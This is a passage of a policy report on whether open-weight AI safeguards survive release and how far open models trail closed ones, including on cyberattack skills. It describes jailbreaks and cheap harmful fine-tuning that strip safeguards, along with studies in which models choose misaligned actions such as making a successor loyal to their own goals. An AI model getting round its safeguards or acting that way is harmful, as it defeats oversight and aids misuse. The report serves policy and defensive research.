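A critic could still object that open weights make little difference, because people also get around the safeguards of closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* makes this objection about fine-tuning, which many developers of closed models offer to customers as a paid service. The $0.20 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo used such a service. On this view, restricting the release of weights does not fix the underlying weakness. MacCarthy uses the same comparison to argue that governments should not exempt open-weight models from safety reviews just because users can remove their safeguards.

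Jailbreaks also support the objection. AISI has found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, for every system it has tested. Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

A skilled attacker may also be able to jailbreak a model without making it much less useful. The two jailbreaks that Anthropic's researchers tested on Claude Opus 4 greatly reduced its score on science questions. But AISI's experts found jailbreaks that extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

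However, well-defended closed models have become much harder to break. AISI tried to make two leading systems, released six months apart, answer harmful biology questions. The earlier system took an expert about 10 minutes to break with a public jailbreak. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a beginner would need far longer.

After an attack succeeds, the developer of a closed model can also look for suspicious requests, block the jailbreak, close the attacker's account or withdraw the fine-tuning service. Bengio and colleagues point out that the host of a closed model can apply a fix for all its users at once, whereas users of an open-weight model can decline one.

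Continued misuse can take more work when the developer hosts the model and can block jailbreaks. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to find each new jailbreak, and the developer blocks it after a week. The attacker then has to spend about 364 hours a year to keep using the model. The one-week figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the developer never notices the attack, the attacker spends seven hours once. Someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model can use that copy indefinitely and give it to others, whether or not the developer notices.

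The reply to the objection is therefore strongest for closed models whose developers invest in defence. AISI found that simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some closed systems, and that even well-defended systems were often easier to break on subjects other than biology. Its experts broke some of the weaker closed systems about as quickly as open-weight ones. The developers of those closed systems can detect attacks and fix the flaws, but if they don't, keeping the weights secret does little to prevent misuse.

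## Can safeguards be made to survive release?

Enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning laborious. Tamper resistance is therefore a question of how much data, computing and skill someone with the weights needs to restore what the developer removed.

Researchers usually measure a safeguard's durability by how much further training it takes to remove, counted in tokens of text or in training steps. At each step, the training program runs a small batch of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly. Ordinary refusals disappear after so few steps that the cost of removing them is negligible. The most durable safeguards so far come from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text.

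### Leaving dangerous material out

If a model has never been trained on a subject, an attacker has no hidden knowledge to uncover and must teach the model that subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary web text and others on the same text without documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. To avoid handling real weapons information, the researchers used a fairly harmless stand-in, the knowledge of virology and laboratory methods covered by a public test called WMDP-Bio.

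Their filter has two stages. A word search looks for terms such as "pathogen" and passes any document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total. A small language model then screens the rest. It might keep a news story about a hospital infection but should remove a paper on making a virus more transmissible. The small model used about 0.83% as much computation as training the main one. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for most of the training text they skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search flagged, more than 8% of the documents.

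The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the biology questions, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text also did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly disabled one of those added safeguards in other models.

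However, an attack of ten thousand steps is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one takes about 10 hours on an H200 accelerator, or $50 at $5 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost.

They expect the data to be harder to get than the computing power. The WMDP tests and accompanying datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and collecting truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. The $50 estimate is for an attacker who already has suitable data. But nobody knows how good the data would have to be, and, as with refusals, only one person has to do the work.

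A filtered model can also use dangerous material that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right paper for the model could also read it. Casper and colleagues add that human experts search the web better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be worse at finding the papers it needs, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this on large models.

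### Making a trained model forget

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), adjusts the weights so that text on a forbidden subject produces meaningless internal numbers, while text on other subjects produces the usual ones. Circuit breaking similarly forces the internal numbers for harmful text away from their original pattern. For a developer who already has a finished model, both are much cheaper than filtering because they don't require training a new one.

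Researchers who propose such methods often report that their safeguards withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands or even tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that the best last for several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. They probably fail this quickly because unlearning, like refusal training, leaves much of the knowledge in the weights, so a model can recover it with much less training than it would need to learn it from scratch. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

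Unlearning helps with the weakness that filtering leaves. In the experiment with abstracts, models with circuit breaking failed to answer even when the abstract they were given contained the answer. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstract, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

### Suppressing knowledge while the model learns

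Casper and colleagues suggested that these methods might last longer if developers used them during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried this in *DETER*, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most heavily medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed text for one step in the opposite direction, adjusting the weights to make medical text harder to predict. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker had to train the model on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model could.

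| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning with RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression required about three times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone in the smallest model and about twenty times as much in the largest. Unlearning added little at any model size. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 16 novels' worth of text, and roughly 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data.

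The count may understate the protection, because a model can pick up the style of medical papers before it learns much medicine. In a longer attack, the suppressed model remained worse than the filtered one at predicting the answers to medical questions. By the end, though, it was no worse than an unsuppressed model whose developers had filtered out individual medical tokens instead of whole documents.

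O'Brien and colleagues also tried training the filtered models on false information, with less success. They rewrote biology papers to include errors and mixed the altered papers into the training text, but this often raised the models' scores on the biology test. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Does filtering work better in larger models?

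Results from small models matter mainly for what they imply about models that people would want to misuse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models, testing sizes up to 1.8 billion weights. Maiwald and colleagues cite a second study that found the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion weights.

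Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. These models predict missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a language model predicts words, and biologists use them to study the effects of mutations. Filtering out viral proteins reduced performance on them more in larger models and hardly changed performance on other proteins.

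The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. At the prices they assumed, the computing cost less than $2 for a model with 150 million weights, about $15 for one with 650 million, and between $47 and $79 for one with 3 billion. If the cost kept rising in proportion to the number of weights, restoring a model with 300 billion would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000. This estimate extrapolates a long way from one kind of model, and it leaves out the cost of finding the data, which is low for viral proteins because most of the sequences are public.

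Casper and colleagues, however, report that filtering was ineffective in a test on gpt-oss, a much larger language model. This may be due more to the particular filter than to the model's size, but it is hard to tell because developers seldom publish how much text they removed or how much computing they used to remove it.

### Shaping a model's dispositions

Developers might also want a released model to keep certain tendencies, such as not deceiving people and not resisting shutdown. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model acquires such tendencies from text about AI in its training data. They trained models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*. About 1% of one model's training text consisted of artificial documents in which an AI faces an important choice and acts well. Some were written as news articles or research papers, others as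 science fiction.

The researchers tested the models on scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. On the scenarios that the extra documents covered, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, while the model with those documents chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most text about AI reduced the rate on the covered scenarios only to 31%.

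The effect lasted through the next stage of training. The researchers trained both models to follow instructions and to prefer better answers, then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model. The other model scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven capability tests.

A developer could add the documents late in pretraining, which would make it practical to treat an existing model. When the researchers added them only in the last 1% of pretraining, the misalignment rate after later training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. Neither figure involved instructing the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. But the researchers did not test reinforcement learning, which the leading developers use heavily. Choosing the right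 answer on a two-option test is also much easier than behaving well through a long task.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues tried to break a closely related method in models with up to 110 billion weights. They invented a shipping business and trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, even when breaking them would be more profitable. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice of ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

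Replacing just 164 of those decisions with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. When the researchers trained another model with reinforcement learning instead of example decisions, the documents increased charter-following by less than a quarter as much when the model answered without reasoning first. Baines and colleagues caution that the leading companies may use better methods than the ones they could study.

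Someone who wanted to change a released model's dispositions could write 164 examples in a few days, so this safeguard would do little against a criminal. But a firm that runs agents may want the good dispositions, in which case it only needs its own fine-tuning not to destroy them. Tice and colleagues report that the effect of their documents survived harmless further training, though the shipping experiment suggests that this depends on what the firm's data reward. If a firm fine-tuned a sales agent on the records of its most successful staff, and a few of them had misled customers, those few records might be enough to undo the developer's work.

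### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because a model can learn such knowledge from only a small share of its training text, whereas it can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost any of it. They tested models that another group had trained on text without toxic material and found that these were not consistently harder to alter than models trained on unfiltered text.

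Text that teaches a model to break into computers is also hard to separate from the rest of the training data. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous capabilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as offensive hacking is to defensive security. A programmer who knows why a program should check the length of its input also knows roughly what can go wrong if it doesn't. A model must find a flaw before it can repair it, and an attacker also needs the model to find flaws.

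A developer could remove hacking manuals and published attack code from the training data, but a good programming model could probably work out much of their contents from ordinary documentation and by trial and error. Removing the underlying skill would mean removing so much programming material that the model would lose one of its most valuable uses.

A model's ability to use material in the prompt is also a more serious problem for cyberattacks than for biological viruses. An attacker can often give the model the program they want to attack, and an agent can run it, watch it crash and try again. This gives the agent information that no filter on the training text could have removed. To make a virus, a person needs facts that may be hard to find, and then has to do laboratory work that the model can't do for them.

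Even in biology, the separation is imperfect. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. This closed 63% of its gap with the original unfiltered model in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning, so the filtered one stayed behind. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, suppressing medical knowledge harmed the models' biology more than their general knowledge. Programming is the subject closest to hacking, so similar damage from suppressing hacking would affect an ability many customers pay for.

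A rule that required filtering would do more to address the danger of biological weapons than that of cyber skill, over which OpenAI slowed its own research in 2026.

### What a mandate could gain

A rule requiring developers to filter training data would avoid one weakness of a rule requiring monitoring. The effect of filtering remains in the weights after release, so an attacker needs resources to restore the missing knowledge.

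The extra computation looks bearable for developers, although it may be higher than 0.83%. *Deep Ignorance* used 80 accelerators for a day and a half to filter its text, or about 2,900 accelerator-hours. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 to train each of their models, which were the same size, so by this measure filtering would take about 14% as much computation as training. That share falls if a developer reuses the filtered text for several models. It should also shrink as models grow, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while training depends on the amount of text multiplied by the number of weights.

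The developer can still provide the removed knowledge to some users. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users, because a developer can teach a filtered model the missing material fairly efficiently. They had closed models in mind, but a developer could also publish the filtered weights and host the complete model for trusted users such as vaccine researchers. Rathi and Radford think the same retraining would be quite expensive for an adversary. Given the $50 estimate for *Deep Ignorance*, this is plausible only if the adversary has trouble getting the data.

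The larger difficulty is that a mandate makes only the developers it binds pay for filtering, while an attacker looks for the cheapest model that is good enough. Suppose three open-weight models are equally capable, and restoring the biology knowledge filtered out of two of them would cost $50,000 per model, including the data. If the third developer never filtered its training text, the attacker can download that model and pay nothing to restore the knowledge. Stronger filtering that raised the cost of restoring the other two to $500,000 each would not raise the attacker's cost.

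Some developers outside the rule might filter anyway, since it costs little and most of their customers would never notice. This makes filtering more likely to spread than a safeguard that slows the model down or annoys its users. But a developer competing for customers in biology would have a reason to leave the material in.

A regulator would also have to check that a filter worked. It could fine-tune the model on the subject that had been filtered out and measure how quickly the knowledge returned. Researchers have not agreed on how to run such a test or whether to measure resistance in training steps, tokens, computing or effort. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a test of hostile fine-tuning before release. A rule could require that restoring the knowledge cost at least a certain amount. The regulator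 could raise that amount as computing became cheaper and attacks improved, but the increase would apply only to new models.

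## How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

A person who downloads a model to avoid safety costs has to accept a weaker model than the best closed one. Researchers measure the difference as a lag in time or as a gap in points between the scores of the best closed and best open-weight models on the same day. Most recent estimates put the lag at three to seven months, depending on which skills the researchers test and the date they measure from.

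### Calculating a lag and a gap

Both calculations use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.60. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, with 153.45. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the leading closed model in Epoch's table was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, with 157.73.

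- Lag: 18 November 2025 to 20 April 2026 = 153 days, or about five months.
- Gap: 157.73 − 151.60 = 6.13 points.

We can convert points into months if we know how fast closed models improve. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, closed models take 6.13 ÷ 14 × 12 = 5.3 months to gain 6.13 points, which is close to the lag calculated from the dates.

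The scores are uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.44 to 159.28, so the model may have been as good as some closed models released well after Gemini 3 Pro. To allow for this, Epoch repeatedly draws a random sample of its benchmark results and recalculates every model's score. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the model scores higher than the leader in at least 5% of the recalculations.

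Epoch did this for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. When it required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which closed models take almost seven months to gain at their recent pace. The four-month figure favors open-weight models because Epoch counted a model that is probably somewhat worse as equal.

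The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 to Kimi's 337.

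### Estimates since 2025

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023, and put the gap at around 7 points. Other estimates cover narrower skills. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, used METR's data on the length of tasks, in human working time, that models complete half the time. It calculated a lag of about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to 291 offensive hacking tasks and found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

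Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber-only version of Epoch's index. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses 60 photographs taken during the assembly of three pieces of IKEA furniture. The most detailed public study of a single field is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

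| Published | Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months (gap about 7 points) |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule (gap 8 points) |
| 2026 | Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Short hacking tasks and simulated network attacks | 4 to 7 months |
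| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of general tasks | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General capability | 93 days (64 at release) |

Open-weight models come closest to closed ones on general benchmarks and trail further on hacking and visual reasoning. According to Lyptus, the length of hacking task that the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models lag by the same 5.7 months, so the best of them should manage tasks about half as long. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex could complete tasks that take a human expert three hours, an open-weight model could probably complete tasks of about an hour and a half.

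### AISI's study of hacking skills

AISI's July 2026 study covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI chose them because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. It then looked for closed models that performed about as well.

The models first attempted 70 tasks that each required a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking encryption. AISI rates 18 as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for people with one to three years' experience, 19 for those with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

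At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks of this kind so that it could compare the results with earlier ones. When it used all 96 and allowed 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

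AISI also tested whether the models could carry out long attacks on simulated computer networks without human help. One simulation, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

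GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. Results on AISI's other simulated networks were broadly similar.

AISI's conclusion that open-weight models trail by four to seven months is therefore based on GLM-5.2, the better of the two. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed by six to ten months.

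AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has fewer networks. When a model stalls, the result also doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks have no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns against applying the result to skills other than hacking.

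The most important limit is that GLM-5.2 caught up with models from February 2026, which predate some of the largest improvements in hacking that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Those improvements came in April with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI says it can't predict from its results whether open-weight models will repeat them.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, the next leading open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached, on average, step 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models AISI had previously tested did so in six and seven.

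The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. At the most serious stage, the attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never reached that stage, whereas the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes call these results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag, but the results suggest that open-weight models in July 2026 had not matched the April improvements.

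Z.ai then announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, beating Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, only those two scored higher than GLM-5.3.

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. They say that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, has strong capabilities of the same kind. By that standard, GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after Mythos Preview.

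Barry's estimate for the same model is longer, at six to seven months, partly because it is based on a stricter standard. A model can be capable of the same kind of attack as Mythos Preview but succeed less often or only against easier targets.

### Why the estimates disagree

#### When the clock stops

Raschka calculates that DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, 130 days earlier, on 12 September 2024. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that R1 still trailed OpenAI's model by 12.1 points on the benchmarks chosen for the study. By its measure, open-weight models closed that gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release.

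Both figures can be right because they measure the lag differently. Raschka counts back from an open-weight model's release to the first closed model that scored at least as high, even if the closed model scored much higher. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long an open-weight model takes to reach a closed model's score. Someone who wants to know when a particular closed model's abilities will become downloadable needs Cloutier and colleagues' longer figure.

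#### Progress in jumps

Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one closed developer makes an advance and pulls ahead, and the others work out how it was done and catch up. Mozilla's figures, reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, show the same pattern. Closed models led by 8.04 percentage points on leading benchmarks in January 2024, by 0.5 points in August 2024, and by close to zero in February 2025, after R1 came out. The lead later widened to 3.3 points as closed models improved at reasoning, so a measurement from a single month can mislead.

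These jumps also make trends hard to extend. Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time to catch up has halved in each era of AI development. Open-weight models didn't match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, but they took only 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. This trend is based on only three eras, each with its own benchmarks, which the researchers chose partly by taste.

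Mozilla's calculation implies an even bolder forecast. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Open-weight models' lag of 4.4 months equals 0.8 of a doubling at the closed models' rate. They would gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month, so they would catch up in under 11 months. Given how often the gap has closed and reopened, this is better evidence that the growth rates are temporary than that open-weight models are about to take the lead.

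#### Public and private tests

Epoch warns that its estimate may understate the lag because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. A plausible reason is that their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. A developer that knows what a test contains can train its model on similar problems, which raises the model's score more than its usefulness.

*GLM-5.3*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, says many companies routinely buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind. It suggests that Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public scores than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because the scores directly affect its share price. Even so, the essay describes GLM-5.3's scores as genuine and says the model's main shortcoming compared with Claude Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol is likely to be a narrower range of strengths.

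Benchmark scores may overstate how well open-weight models compare with closed ones. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues assembled, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it.

#### Models that nobody outside can use

Estimates of the lag normally count from the day a closed developer releases a model, although the developer may have had it for months. Cloutier and colleagues report a gap of 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5. According to Interconnects, Z.ai probably takes only days to release a model after training it.

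Long waits before release can change the measured lag considerably. If Anthropic had also held Fable 5.1 for 114 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have trailed it by 178 days at release instead of 64. But Cloutier and colleagues point out that long waits are not new. They may help explain why the measured lag is short, but not why it has shrunk.

#### What a person can run at home

These estimates are all for the best open-weight model, which may be too large for most people to run. On a hardware chart in Mozilla's report, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 52.6, about 10 points below the top score. The best that fits on a single accelerator scores 40, about 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier's performance within a year. A well-funded company can therefore escape a safety cost months before a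 hobbyist with a home computer can.

### What sets the lag

#### Computing power

Closed developers generally use far more computing to train their models, but open-weight developers have come close to their results with much less. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, which scored 150.00 on Epoch's index in August 2025. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.22 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴, or one eleventh as many. It also scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch estimates took 86 times as many operations to train. Epoch marks the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change this conclusion.

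Computing power probably matters more for reaching a capability first than for matching it later. A leading developer has to try many methods that fail, and the computing figures for the finished model don't include those experiments. A company that follows already knows that the capability is achievable and often knows roughly how to achieve it.

Hindustan Times quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as arguing that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because it makes too few advanced chips of its own. The newspaper contrasts this with Z.ai's claim that it trained GLM-5.2 entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. If that claim is true, a developer can come within months of the frontier on Chinese chips, but China may still make too few of them for a developer to take the lead.

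#### Known methods

The methods behind a model are sometimes public before the model is released. Cloutier and colleagues note that by mid-2024 every major developer was publishing research on letting models use more computing for each answer. OpenAI released o1-preview that September, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a developer can improve a model without training a new one from scratch. Z.ai says it kept the underlying model from GLM-5.2, released in June, and extended only the later training, using more computing power and a wider variety of practice tasks. In these tasks, a model tries something, such as repairing a program, and learns from whether it worked. Interconnects reports that American data companies have begun selling such tasks to Chinese developers. A Chinese company might therefore buy the same tasks as an American one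 and release the resulting model sooner.

### The dispute over distillation

A developer can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a closed model's answers. This takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. In mid-2026, distillation became the most disputed explanation for the short lag.

Amodei argues that "industrial-scale distillation operations" let China build much better models than its supply of chips would otherwise allow. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones, but not make them equal. He wants the government to ban industrial-scale distillation, along with sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese AI companies.

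Tom's Hardware reports that in September 2026 three US government agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) alleged that Moonshot had extracted data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Mozilla's report calls the claim "asserted, and unshown".

There is also some indirect evidence. Although Interconnects is sceptical of Amodei's explanation, it mentions a recent paper that found simple ways to extract the reasoning of closed models. It says Chinese developers could certainly use these methods on a large scale. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at building attacks on software. Closed models may refuse many such requests, leaving few useful answers to copy. But the results would look the same if Moonshot had spent less effort on the model's hacking ability.

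Interconnects gives several reasons to think that distillation is not the main reason Chinese models stay so close. A company can copy a model's answers, but not the practice tasks, the systems for running them at scale or the methods for combining them. Z.ai says GLM-5.3's improvement came from these. Z.ai has been developing its models since 2021 and recruits from Tsinghua University, one of China's best. It also releases its models quickly, while OpenAI and Anthropic spend months testing theirs. Interconnects considers this probably the largest single reason.

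The release dates also limit what Moonshot could have gained from Fable 5 in particular. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 37 days later, on 16 July. Moonshot had enough time to collect Fable 5's answers and use them in the last stages of training, but probably not enough for them to shape the bulk of a model with 2.8 trillion weights. It could have learned from earlier Claude models over a longer period.

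The government's accusation concerns Moonshot, while Interconnects' best evidence concerns Z.ai, so distillation could matter a great deal to one company and little to the other. Nobody has published an estimate of how many months it saves either of them. The companies in the dispute also have a stake in its outcome. Anthropic sells access to closed models, though Amodei denies that he is protecting that business. Nvidia, which led an industry letter defending open-weight models, sells the chips that people use to run them. The letter describes distillation as a standard technique and asks the government to act only against direct misappropriation.

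If Amodei is right, closed developers could lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking bulk collection of their models' answers. This would help much less if Interconnects is right, because Chinese companies could still use known methods, buy practice tasks and release their models within days.

### The choice to publish the weights

People can't download a model until its developer publishes the weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model. Z.ai planned to let selected security companies test GLM-5.3 first, then offer it as a paid service, and publish the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Interconnects reported that this would take about two weeks.

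The industry analyst firm RedMonk concluded in September 2026 that these delays have grown longer overall and that developers now wait more for commercial reasons than for safety reviews, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but it took 96 days to publish those of Llama 3.1 and kept the later Muse Spark closed. Moonshot attached stricter licence conditions to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2. Alibaba lets people use a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max freely but restricts commercial use of the largest version.

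Developers give weights away for different reasons. Nvidia hopes to sell more hardware, and Alibaba wants to attract customers to its cloud service. RedMonk thinks companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have no comparable business to support their models, have a harder time, although the Chinese government helps fund them. If financial pressure led them to keep their best models closed, open models would fall further behind.

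Raschka's figures indicate how much the gap depends on Chinese developers. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had come out two days earlier and was 177 days behind.

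## How does that lag limit a safety requirement?

A closed developer that is four months ahead of every downloadable model can use some of that lead for safety. How long the lead lasts depends on whether safety measures reduce it by a fixed amount or keep reducing it. The formulas below, a simplification made for this report, express this difference exactly. Later parts of the section test their assumptions.

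### A requirement that slows closed developers down

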